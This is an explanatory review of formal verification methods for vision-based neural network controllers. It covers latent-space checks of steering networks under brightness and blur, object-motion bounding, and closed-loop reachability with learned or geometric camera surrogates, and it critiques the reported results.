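| | Deeper decoder | 66 | 35.3 s |
| | ResNet18-sized decoder | 0 | none proved |
| | Encoding head, three versions | 95 to 96 | 0.4 to 1.9 s |

With the encoding head, the method also proved 92 to 96 of 100 checks on ResNet18 networks for faces, traffic signs and 3D objects, and 93 on a MobileNetv2 network for traffic signs. The times are good evidence that leaving out the decoder reduces computation. The counts are harder to compare because each setup has its own latent space, so a segment in one doesn't represent the same images as a segment in another.

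Regions gave much weaker results. In the setup with 32 code numbers, the largest box that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify extended 0.01 in each direction, and fewer than 10% of the checks at that size succeeded. These boxes are closer to SEVIN's polytopes than a segment is, because they let every code number vary at once.

A decoded counterexample may not fool the original network, because the decoder isn't an exact inverse of the encoder. Only 34% of the decoded counterexamples for faces fooled it, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the ones that failed raised these shares to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

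The proof also depends on whether Z contains the changes the user has in mind. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the codes of intermediate poses lie from the path between the two end poses. The distances were smaller than in an untrained latent space but not zero, so head positions halfway through a turn may lie outside the verified set.

For a steering network, one could train a single code number to represent brightness and verify an axis set along it. But the encoding head can't change the number of dimensions, so the code must be the same length as the layer the head is attached to. The codes in these experiments had between 32 and 1,024 numbers, compared with SEVIN's eight. Each controller would also need its own latent space.

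### Moving objects within the image

Norm balls poorly describe shifts in the position of a lane line or another object. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) handles such movements by treating each object separately. It divides the scene into a background and objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and uses the system's state to determine how each object moves. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the two joint angles determine the rotation of both links and the point where the second is attached.

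For each object, an existing tool called DeepG computes linear lower and upper bounds on every pixel as functions of the movement. It finds candidate bounds by sampling movements, then corrects them until they are guaranteed to hold over the whole range. Estornell and colleagues apply it to the masks as well, then put the picture back together with the standard formula for layering images. With one object, a pixel is

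y = (1 − a)y₀ + a·y₁

where y₀ is the background, y₁ the object and a the mask, which is 1 where the object fully covers the pixel. Suppose the background is 0.4, the object is 0.9 and the mask lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The pixel is then 0.4 + 0.5a, which runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Bounding the two terms separately would give 0.34 to 0.86, because it would allow the mask to have different values in each. Estornell and colleagues use a modified CROWN that carries the linear bounds through the blending, and then through the controller.

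The experiments tested the method on three simple control tasks, Acrobot, CartPole and Pendulum, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels and controllers of six fully connected layers. Bounding the image took between 4 and 26 seconds at the highest resolution, and between 0.4 and 5 seconds at 25 by 25. The method then uses the bounds on the controller's action to bound the system's next state.

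Estornell and colleagues object that learned image models, including SEVIN's autoencoder, may leave out images that the controller will receive. Their own guarantee depends on a correct description of the scene. They acknowledge that it also needs access to the system's state and a scene that can be divided into separate objects, which suits simulators better than real roads. A straight lane line that moves sideways would fit the method well, but a bend that tightens as the car approaches would not, because the line changes shape instead of only moving, rotating or growing.

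The output requirement also has to change. A controller should give similar actions when the light changes but different ones when the lane line moves. The method of Estornell and colleagues allows for this by checking where the system ends up, so it needs no fixed label for the image.

### Choosing an input set

| Input set | What a proof covers | What one has to trust about the images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
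| Pixel norm ball | One frame under any small pixel changes | Nothing | One input per pixel, so usually only small radii are provable |
| Augmented latent polytope | All decoded images in the polytope, from many roads | The decoder reproduces roads and alterations, and the label fits every blend | A new autoencoder for each alteration and level, then a short check |
| Brightness or blur parameter | One frame at every strength in the range | The formula matches real light or blur | One input, but a separate check for each frame |
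| Learned blur network | One background at every setting of the blur | The network matches the blur model | Training once, then a check for each background |
| Invertible encoding head | Every image whose code is in the set | The intended changes have codes in the set | A model for each controller, with 32 to 1,024 inputs in the tests |
| Moving objects | One scene over a range of positions | The masks and movements match the real scene | A hand-built scene and up to 26 seconds to bound an image |

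For brightness and simple blur, an explicit parameter gives a clearer guarantee than an augmented polytope, because the verifier checks exactly the range in the specification. Retraining makes more sense for rain or low sun, where collecting images is easier than writing a formula. The main advantage of the latent polytope is that one check covers many roads.

SEVIN could keep that advantage and still state the brightness range explicitly, by applying the formula to the output of its original decoder:

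H(z, δ) = F(min(1, (1 + δ)D(z)))

This network has nine inputs. The verifier would check every code in a clean polytope at every brightness in the range, without needing a new autoencoder. If a specification held at δ = 0 but failed at δ = −0.4, the change in brightness would be the only possible cause. For blur, the strength s would replace δ, and the network would blend D(z) with its blurred copy.

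Both δ and the decoded pixels vary, so the verifier also has to relax their product, as Estornell and colleagues do for the products in their blending formula. This could loosen the bounds. The result would still depend on the decoder. Applying it to real frames would require measuring the difference between F((1 + δ)x) and F((1 + δ)x̂), with clipping, across the whole brightness range, since a reconstruction error that hardly affects steering in daylight may matter more in a dark image.

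## What the driving experiments found

Parameshwaran and Wang tried SEVIN on two steering networks, first with clean images and then with brightened, darkened and blurred ones. They ran 60 checks in the latent space, plus four on raw pixels for comparison.

### The track and the two controllers

All the frames and steering labels come from one custom track, which Parameshwaran and Wang drew in RoadRunner, a road-design program, and loaded into the CARLA simulator. They describe the track as single-lane in the text but as two-lane in a figure caption.

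The controllers are called NvidiaNet and ResNet18. The first name suggests NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. The standard ResNet18 is an image-recognition network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters, over 40 times as many as the NVIDIA network. The paper doesn't list the layers of either controller, so the controllers may differ from the standard designs. It also doesn't report the number of frames, the controllers' steering errors on the validation frames, or any test of how well they drive the track.

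The experiments needed seven autoencoders, one for clean frames and one for each of the three brightness and three blur levels. Each autoencoder trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training frames. Training ran on two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN ran on one RTX 3090.

### Clean images

Both controllers satisfy all five specifications on clean images. The table gives the verification times in seconds.

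| Specification | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁, never right on left-turn codes | 0.417 | 0.634 |
| φ₂, never left on right-turn codes | 0.443 | 0.702 |
| φ₃, −0.4 to −0.1 | 0.412 | 0.680 |
| φ₄, −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.575 |
| φ₅, 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.638 | 0.822 |

These results can't be explained by a decoder that produces the same blurry road for every code, because the steering value would then be the same everywhere and φ₃ and φ₅ couldn't both hold. The decoder must carry some information about the bend into the image, and both controllers must respond to it.

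SEVIN's verification times are surprisingly short. Hanspal and Lomuscio checked only segments between two codes, yet their proofs through a small decoder took 6.8 seconds or more on average, and none succeeded with their largest decoder. SEVIN's decoder has up to 512 channels in a layer, and its regions extend in all eight dimensions. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different verifiers and images. SEVIN's polytopes may also be so small that most ReLUs never change state within them, which would make the linear bounds nearly exact. The paper doesn't give the polytopes' sizes, which would help to test that explanation.

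φ₅ took the longest for both controllers. NvidiaNet needed about 55% more time for it than for φ₃, its mirror image on left bends. The verifier may have had to refine its bounds further because the controller meets φ₅ by a smaller margin. φ₅ is also the specification that fails most often on altered images.

### Brightness and blur

In the published table, 45 of the 50 checks on altered images hold. "Not proved" stands for the paper's UNSAT result, which covers both violated and undecided cases.

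| Controller and alteration | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ | φ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet, brightness 80–120% | holds | holds | holds | holds | not proved |
| NvidiaNet, brightness 60–140% | holds | holds | holds | holds | not proved |
| NvidiaNet, blur 1–2 pixels | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| NvidiaNet, blur 3–4 pixels | holds | holds | holds | holds | not proved |
| ResNet18, brightness 80–120% | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
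| ResNet18, brightness 60–140% | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| ResNet18, brightness 50–150% | holds | not proved | holds | holds | not proved |
| ResNet18, blur 1–2 pixels | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| ResNet18, blur 3–4 pixels | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| ResNet18, blur 5–6 pixels | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Parameshwaran and Wang report no results for NvidiaNet at the third level of either alteration.

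All five failures concern right bends, while the matching specifications for left bends always hold. One possible reason is that the networks saw fewer right bends in training, since a car that drives around a closed track in one direction turns more one way than the other. Counting the frames in each steering group would show whether they did. Adding a mirrored copy of every frame, with the sign of its steering value reversed, would balance the two directions.

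NvidiaNet's failures look fairly mild. At the levels where it fails φ₅, it still passes φ₂, so it never steers left in the region for positive steering values. If the φ₅ region lies inside that larger region, any real violation of φ₅ must be a right turn that is too weak or too strong. The regions may not be nested, though, because SEVIN centres each one on the mean of its own group.

ResNet18's failure on φ₂ could be worse, because it might mean the network steers left on a right bend. It could also be trivial, since an output of −0.001 on an almost straight road breaks the requirement. The verifier's numerical lower bound would help distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

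### Violated or undecided?

Parameshwaran and Wang give no running time for any of the five failures, and no counterexample that someone could decode and inspect. The verifier labels violated and undecided cases differently, so Parameshwaran and Wang could have shown which kind each failure was just by copying its label into the table.

An undecided result also means little without the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues define every problem in the verification competition by a property, a network and a timeout. The SEVIN paper states no timeout, so a reader can't tell whether the verifier stopped after ten seconds or an hour. More time might not have helped, since α,β-CROWN isn't guaranteed to settle every case when the decoder ends in sigmoids.

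The missing times are weak evidence that the runs ended undecided. The tool usually searches for counterexamples first, and a successful search would probably have finished quickly and produced a time to report. However, the authors may have left out the times of all failed checks.

### Where the text and the table disagree

The published text differs from the table in three places:

- According to the text, NvidiaNet fails φ₅ at both levels of both alterations. In the table it passes at a blur of 1–2 pixels.
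- The text has ResNet18 beginning to fail at the third level of both alterations, but the table shows it passing every blur check.
- All the checks supposedly took less than a second, yet one run in the table took 1.816 seconds.

The sentence about ResNet18 is probably left over from an earlier draft. In the January 2025 preprint, Parameshwaran and Wang reported that ResNet18 failed φ₃, φ₄ and φ₅ at a blur of 5–6 pixels, which fits the sentence. NvidiaNet also failed φ₃ in all four of its tests on altered images. The preprint therefore had 12 failures, compared with five in the published table.

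| Checks that hold | January preprint | Published table |
|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet, levels 1 and 2 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| ResNet18, levels 1 and 2 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| ResNet18, level 3 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Seven verdicts changed from failing to holding between the two versions, and none changed the other way. New runs with retrained networks or a longer time limit could explain this, as could corrected copying mistakes. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without code or verifier logs.

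The reported times appear to contain at least one copying mistake. In the preprint, three of ResNet18's times at the third blur level (0.7109, 0.6132 and 0.5860 seconds) match its times for the same specifications at the third brightness level to all four decimals. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce three such matches. Two of these times are also listed for failed checks, although every other failure in the table has a dash instead of a time. The published table still gives 0.7109 seconds for φ₁ at the third level of both blur and brightness. The results for the third blur level (5–6 pixels) are therefore the least reliable in the table, and they include three of the seven changed verdicts.

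### How much faster is the latent space?

To support the claim of scalability, Parameshwaran and Wang also ran α,β-CROWN directly on the controllers, with the pixels as inputs, but only for the two safety specifications and only for brightness. The specifications held in all four checks. The paper doesn't give the brightness level, so the table compares these checks with SEVIN's runs at 80–120%.

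| Controller and specification | Pixels | Latent space | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet, φ₁ | 3.213 s | 0.412 s | 7.8 |
| NvidiaNet, φ₂ | 4.165 s | 0.374 s | 11.1 |
| ResNet18, φ₁ | 4.257 s | 0.619 s | 6.9 |
| ResNet18, φ₂ | 4.958 s | 0.565 s | 8.8 |

The paper describes the pixel runs as almost ten times slower, but the factor is 8.4 over all four checks combined. The ratios are similar at 60–140% brightness. At 50–150%, SEVIN failed to prove φ₂ for ResNet18, so there is no matching result to compare. The paper's statement that all these specifications hold under both methods is therefore true only for the first two brightness levels.

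A bigger problem is that the two methods don't check the same images. SEVIN covers decoded images, while the pixel method covers a box in which each pixel varies independently between two limits. The paper doesn't give these limits, although they largely determine how hard the problem is. If the box has no width, it contains a single image, and verifying it only requires running the network once. If the box is wide, it may contain images for which the specification should fail.

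It's also unclear how many boxes the pixel runs checked. Parameshwaran and Wang write that they calculated the limits "for all images" in the left-turn and right-turn groups, which could mean they used one large box around each group. Those two boxes would almost certainly overlap, because both groups contain nearly identical frames of straight road. Both safety specifications could then hold only if the controller's output were exactly zero for every image in the overlap.

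So the experiments more likely used a separate small box around each image. The reported time could then be for one image or for the whole group, and the comparison can't be interpreted without knowing which. Suppose a group has 5,000 images. If each image took 3.2 seconds, checking them all would take almost four and a half hours, and SEVIN's single check would be far more than ten times faster. If 3.2 seconds is the total, each image took less than a millisecond, and pixel verification was already very fast.

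Parameshwaran and Wang attribute the speedup to the smaller input. This can't fully explain it, because the added decoder lengthens each backward bounding pass. A small input does help if the verifier splits the input region or carries bounds forward from the input. But they don't report the verifier's settings or the number of splits, so the speedup could also come from an easier input set or from checking fewer regions.

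The times also leave out training the autoencoder, which the pixel method doesn't need. SEVIN saves about 3.7 seconds per check on average, so if training one autoencoder took an hour, it would take nearly 1,000 checks to recover that time. Each autoencoder in these experiments was used for at most ten checks. An engineer who tests many versions of a controller on the same road could reach 1,000. For a single controller, a better reason to use SEVIN is that it covers variations between frames that small pixel boxes leave out.

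### Is ResNet18 more robust?

Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that ResNet18 handles altered images better than NvidiaNet. The two controllers can be compared only at the first two levels, where ResNet18 passes all 20 checks and NvidiaNet passes 17. NvidiaNet's three failures all concern φ₅, so the published evidence for the ranking is limited to one steering band. The preprint reported a larger gap, with 20 passes against 13. At the third level, ResNet18 fails two checks, including the only failed safety check in the published table, but NvidiaNet has no results at that level for comparison.

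The two controllers presumably share the autoencoder for each level, so comparing them at the same level is more reliable than comparing one controller across levels. For example, ResNet18 may fail φ₂ at 50–150% brightness only because the autoencoder for that level is worse. Training several autoencoders on the same frames with different random starting weights would show how often a verdict changes by chance.

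The comparison between controllers isn't entirely fair even though they share an autoencoder, because the same reconstruction error can affect them differently. Decoded images tend to be slightly smoother than camera frames. If NvidiaNet relies on sharp edges and ResNet18 doesn't, NvidiaNet could fail on decoded images but still steer correctly on real dark or blurred frames. An undecided result could also reflect the network's structure, since some networks are harder to bound than others even when they steer equally well.

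A simpler test, without a decoder or a verifier, would avoid both problems. It would run the two controllers on the same altered validation frames and measure how much their steering errors grow compared with clean frames. This wouldn't prove anything about images outside the dataset, but it would show whether brightness and blur increase NvidiaNet's errors more than the other controller's.

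## From one camera frame to a whole drive

A controller can pass all of SEVIN's single-frame checks and still steer out of the lane, even if its errors are far smaller than the specifications allow. Small errors add up over a drive, and each action changes the next image.

Suppose the car is on a right bend with a radius of 40 metres. If we again assume that a steering value of 0.4 keeps the car on a bend with a 25-metre radius, and that curvature is proportional to the steering value, the correct value is 0.25. Let y be the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, and ψ its heading relative to the lane in radians, also positive to the right. The car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

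| Steering value on the bend | Starting position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | centred | crosses the outer edge after about 41 metres |
| 0.25 + 0.05y | 0.2 metres right of centre | crosses the inner edge after about 30 metres |
| 0.24 − 0.05y − 1.4ψ | centred | settles about 0.2 metres left of centre |

All three controllers satisfy φ₂ and φ₅ until the car leaves the lane, since their outputs stay between 0.1 and 0.4. The first steers 0.01 too weakly, a fifteenth of the error that φ₅ allows here, and never corrects it. The second reacts to the car's position but steers the wrong way. The third has the same 0.01 error as the first, but it responds to the car's drift, so the error only shifts the car slightly.

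The controllers differ in how they react to images taken when the car is off-centre. Such images are probably rare in SEVIN's data, because the autopilot that recorded the frames kept to the lane. A controller may also steer wrongly on one frame and recover on the next, so a failed single-frame check doesn't show that the car would leave the road.

### Closing the loop with a surrogate

Proving something about a whole drive takes a model of the car's motion and a model of the camera. Write s for the state, such as the car's position, heading and speed. Leaving out a term for outside disturbances, one step of the loop in the notation of Akinwande and colleagues is roughly

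sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + δ [ f(sₜ) + B F(g(sₜ, zₜ)) ]

Here δ is the length of the time step, f describes how the state changes without control, and B describes how the action affects the state. The surrogate g replaces the camera, producing an image from the state sₜ and a latent value zₜ, which represents everything else that affects the image, such as lighting.

SEVIN's decoder can't serve as g because the method never relates codes to the car's position, so once the car has moved, nothing determines which codes describe the next frame. A decoder that also takes the state as input would provide that relation.

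The reachable set Rₜ contains every state the system can be in after t steps. It starts as the set of initial states, and each later set follows from the one before:

Rₜ₊₁ = { all next states from any s in Rₜ and any z in Z }

where Z is the set of allowed latent values. A reach-avoid specification names a goal set G and an unsafe set A. It requires every trajectory to enter G at some step, and no Rₜ to share a state with A. For emergency braking, G contains the states with zero speed and A those with no distance left to the obstacle.

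Verifiers can rarely compute Rₜ exactly, so they compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. This larger set can intersect A even when Rₜ doesn't. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so over hundreds of steps the excess can grow until it makes up most of the set.

### Why the computed sets outgrow the real ones

The aircraft example of Katz and colleagues has a state of two numbers, the distance p from the runway's centreline and the heading error θ. They change by

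p′ = p + vΔt sin θ,  θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

with a speed v of 5 m/s, a wheelbase L of 5 metres and a steering angle φ. The controller estimates p and θ from the image and sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The surrogate is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values. They used the equations of motion to turn those limits into a rectangle of possible next states, and counted every cell the rectangle touched as reachable.

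They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions with a small heading error. The reachable set from anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft is near the edge, pointing outwards, and probably has no room left to turn.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two sources of overestimation in this procedure. The first arises when the verifier records only the range of the control u and ignores how u depends on the state x. Suppose the next state is x′ = x + u and the controller is u = −0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, x′ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But the verifier adds the range of x to the range of u, which is −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to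 1.5. The computed set grows although every real trajectory moves towards zero. The remedy is to attach the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier bounds x + u = 0.5x directly.

The second source is rounding up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduce it by unrolling the loop, which means joining several copies of the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion into one deep network and rounding only at the end.

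On the taxiing problem, attaching the equations of motion for even a single step made α,β-CROWN fail, because its initial loose bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks. The final reachable set shrank from 661 cells with the earlier method to 383 with the equations of motion included, and to 240 with two steps unrolled as well. Verifying two steps took about 3,955 hours of computation, compared with 51 for one.

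The second test is a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into 100 × 100 cells. The controller acts 20 times a second on greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. When α,β-CROWN analysed one step at a time, it couldn't prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away moving at under 0.3 m/s. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but a cell is 60 centimetres long. After each step, the car's possible positions extend slightly into the next cell, and the method counts that whole cell as reachable. This repeats until the car seems to hit the obstacle.

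Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When Cai and colleagues let the controller act only ten times a second, it caused slightly more collisions, but the share of undecided cells fell from 39% to 7% because the car moved farther between roundings. A weakness in the analysis rather than in the controller had therefore left most of those cells undecided.

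### A surrogate with no random inputs

Latent values also enlarge the sets, since the verifier must allow for all of them at every step. *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes these latent values. A world model is a network that learns to predict what a system will observe, and the one in this paper produces exactly one image for each state. Its training loss compares the pixels of the real and generated images, with extra weight on dark pixels, which in these tasks usually belong to the moving object. The loss also compares the controller's actions on the two images, a term that SEVIN's loss lacks.

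The first version, from December 2025, tests three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum). A revised version adds a braking car. A verifier checks whether the system is in its goal set after 20 steps. This is weaker than a full reach-avoid specification because it does not constrain the steps in between.

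Geng and colleagues also estimate how far the real system can stray from the surrogate, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. They start both systems from the same randomly chosen states, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories for each start. With k such distances sorted from smallest to largest, the allowance for 95% confidence is the one at position

r = ⌈0.95 (k + 1)⌉

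where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 starts, for example, this is the 95th smallest distance. With fewer than 19 starts, r exceeds k and the method gives no finite allowance. The verifier's final set, enlarged by this allowance on every side, must still fit inside the goal. The ε that SEVIN would need covers one frame, whereas this allowance covers a whole trajectory, including all the knock-on effects of earlier errors.

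A cell counts as successful if all 100 simulated runs from it reach the goal. The last two columns below show how many of the successful cells the verifier proved.

| Task | Goal | Allowance | Proved for the surrogate | Proved with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole within 12° of upright | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | position at least 0.5 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | angle within ±0.15 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

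In CartPole, an allowance of 0.093 radians (5.3 degrees) means the computed set has to end within 6.7 degrees of upright instead of 12. Geng and colleagues point out that small errors also grow quickly in this task.

The 95% applies to a start drawn at random from the whole initial region, not to each cell. CartPole has 3,600 cells of equal size, so if starts are spread evenly, all the exceptions could lie in the same 180 cells, including some that have a proof.

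With a GAN as the surrogate, the verifier proved only 76% of the successful cells in both CartPole and Pendulum. This comparison depends on the range allowed for the GAN's latents, which Geng and colleagues set to ±0.8, following Katz and colleagues. The GAN's MountainCar figures are hard to interpret. If they are read like the rest of the table, the verifier passed every cell, but according to the text it rejected every cell.

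Even without the latents, the images are hard to bound. In the revised version, Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of the excess size of their sets to the image and controller networks, and the rest to the equations of motion. The networks' share rises with the size of the starting region, so they are the main reason large cells are undecided.

### Sunlight as a latent

A deterministic surrogate always shows the same road in the same light. Akinwande and colleagues (September 2026) object that this omits the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. They also object to latents without physical meaning, a criticism that applies to both GANs and SEVIN's codes. They argue against using autoencoders as surrogates but do not test them, since their experiments compare only GANs and their own world models.

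Their own surrogate keeps the latents but ties each one to a measurable quantity. For colour images of the braking task, there is a single latent, the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. A layer turns the state into a coarse picture, and three transposed convolutions enlarge it. The latent then acts on each channel h of the picture by

h → (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The state determines where things are in the image, and the sun changes only how bright each channel is.

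The verifier can bound every operation in this network. The product γh needs a relaxation of its own, because both factors vary. If γ is at least a and h is at least c, then (γ − a)(h − c) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

γh ≥ cγ + ah − ac

The right-hand side is linear in γ and h, so bound propagation can use it. The other combinations of the two ranges' endpoints give three more such inequalities.

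With such a latent, an engineer can tell that a proof covers every altitude of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead. The verifier even allows the sun to jump between these extremes every 0.05 seconds. The proof therefore covers every drive in steady light, along with many impossible drives that can only make the property harder to prove. It doesn't cover rain, fog or other traffic, because no latent represents them.

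### What the fidelity scores measure

Akinwande and colleagues assessed the surrogates' accuracy by comparing generated images with simulator frames held out from the world models' training. RMSE is the typical error per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the pattern of light and dark within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
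|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Full GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models outperform the GANs in every comparison, but their margin in the colour test is partly due to the set-up. The colour world model received the sun's true altitude for each frame, while the GAN had to use the middle of its latent range. Nobody has published the training frames for the two braking GANs, so the two may have been trained on different scenes. The taxiing comparison is more convincing because the simplified GAN was trained on the test frames and still did worse.

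Even the best braking model is off by 0.12 for a typical pixel, and pixel scores don't measure how much that error changes the braking command. Like Parameshwaran and Wang, Akinwande and colleagues didn't fit the surrogate to the controller, so training doesn't penalise an error more heavily when it affects the braking.

These scores also use one image per state, whereas a proof covers a set of images, and it matters for the proof whether the real frame lies in or near that set. Katz and colleagues had come closer to measuring this. For each training image, they used a verifier to search for the latent value whose generated image is closest to it. Their recall metric is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black.

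The metric gave clearly larger distances for one of two simplified generators, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. Recall is the right thing to measure here because a missing image can make a proof misleading, while a superfluous one only makes it harder. However, Katz and colleagues computed recall on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones. The controller can also still choose a different action for a nearby image.

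Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. All of these scores use a simulator in place of a real camera.

### Deciding 10,000 cells

To verify the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues combined several analyses and applied them to each of the 10,000 cells:

1. Falsification simulates thousands of random starts and latent values. One confirmed collision marks the whole cell as falsified.
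2. Forward analysis bounds the reachable set step by step, with linear bounds of the kind α,β-CROWN uses. The cell is verified if the car's speed is certain to reach zero before its distance can.
3. Refinement tunes the slopes of the bounding lines and splits undecided cells into as many as 36 parts, or 144 for three stubborn ones.
4. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
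5. Backward analysis starts from the collision and bounds the set of states that could lead to it in the time left. If the forward set at some intermediate step lies outside that set, the car is safe.

Meeting in the middle helps because forward bounds get looser with every step. For example, forward analysis might show that after two seconds the car is at least 21 metres away and moving at no more than 10 m/s. In this benchmark the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so it stops within about 20 metres whatever the network does. The verifier then doesn't need to bound any more images.

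| Decided by | Greyscale, with the GAN | Colour, with the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Slope tuning and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

In greyscale, the procedure decided every cell, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. It verified 6,536 cells and falsified 3,464, one more than their simulations had found. In colour, it decided over 80% of cells and left 1,825 undecided. It has failed on only three of these so far, and the rest have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

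How quickly the car can slow down determines how many of these cells test the controller at all. The car decelerates at 7.93 m/s² under full braking and 2.53 m/s² without braking. From a speed v, it therefore stops in about v²/15.86 metres at best and v²/5.06 metres at worst. Applying these distances to the grid, with a small correction for the 0.05-second steps, divides the cells into three groups.

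| Kind of cell | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| The car stops in time even if it never brakes | 3,780 |
| From some states in the cell, even full braking is too late | 3,310 |
| The outcome depends on the controller | 2,910 |

The first number nearly matches the 3,774 greyscale cells that backward analysis verified. They are probably the same cells, and in them it makes no difference what the camera shows. Backward analysis also decided all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified, so their proofs were probably all of this easy kind. The newer result goes much further, because in the other 2,762 verified cells the car has to brake, and the proof shows that it brakes enough.

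By the same count, the colour result looks less complete. If its 4,677 verified cells include all the easy ones, only about 900 of them depend on the controller. The 1,825 open cells would then make up more than 60% of all controller-dependent cells.

The greyscale proof also covers very little variation in the images. It uses the earlier GAN, which had the lowest SSIM in the comparison, and keeps each of the four latents within ±0.01. Cai and colleagues describe the latents as coming from a standard normal distribution. Only about 0.8% of values from that distribution fall within ±0.01, and all four latents do so in about four of every billion draws. The surrogate is therefore nearly deterministic in practice. Deciding every greyscale cell is good evidence that the procedure works, but much weaker evidence that the car would brake safely in varied conditions.

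The colour result uses a better surrogate but a simpler controller. The published colour benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, whose outputs verifiers can bound only loosely. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a small convolutional network that has an average error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for an attention network of the published size. In a test limited to ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network.

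### Cameras written as geometry

A known scene allows a surrogate with no training at all. In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

f X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a lane line painted 1.75 metres to the right appears 17.5 pixels from the centre at a distance of 10 metres. If the car may be up to 0.2 metres off-centre, that point lies between 15.5 and 19.5 pixels.

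NNLander-VeriF, the aircraft-landing method of Santa Cruz and Shoukry, builds such formulas into a network and joins it to the controller. Geng and colleagues describe related methods that use the geometry to bound the camera's output with an interval image, in which each pixel has a range of values. In the lane example, if the road has brightness 0.4 and the line 0.9, pixels in the strip from 15.5 to 19.5 could have any brightness between those values. Pixels that show road from every allowed position stay at exactly 0.4.

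An interval image is guaranteed to contain every view that the formula produces from the allowed positions, so coverage doesn't need to be checked with a recall metric. Learned surrogates lack this guarantee. Because each pixel varies independently, the interval image also contains impossible pictures, with two lines in the strip or none. Smaller cells narrow the strip and remove most of these impossible pictures.

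The drawback is that someone has to know the scene. Katz and colleagues object that an exact mapping from state to image often doesn't exist in complicated real-world settings, and Cai and colleagues think geometric camera models don't apply to complex scenes. The formula also specifies where a line appears but not how worn the paint is or whether a tree shades it, so the guarantee covers only roads that look like the formula's drawing.

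SEVIN's experiments come close to meeting the requirement. Parameshwaran and Wang drew the track themselves, so its geometry is known, and they cropped the frames to little more than lane markings. With a geometric camera model of that track, one could try to verify whether either controller stays in its lane for a whole lap, at least for the drawn markings.
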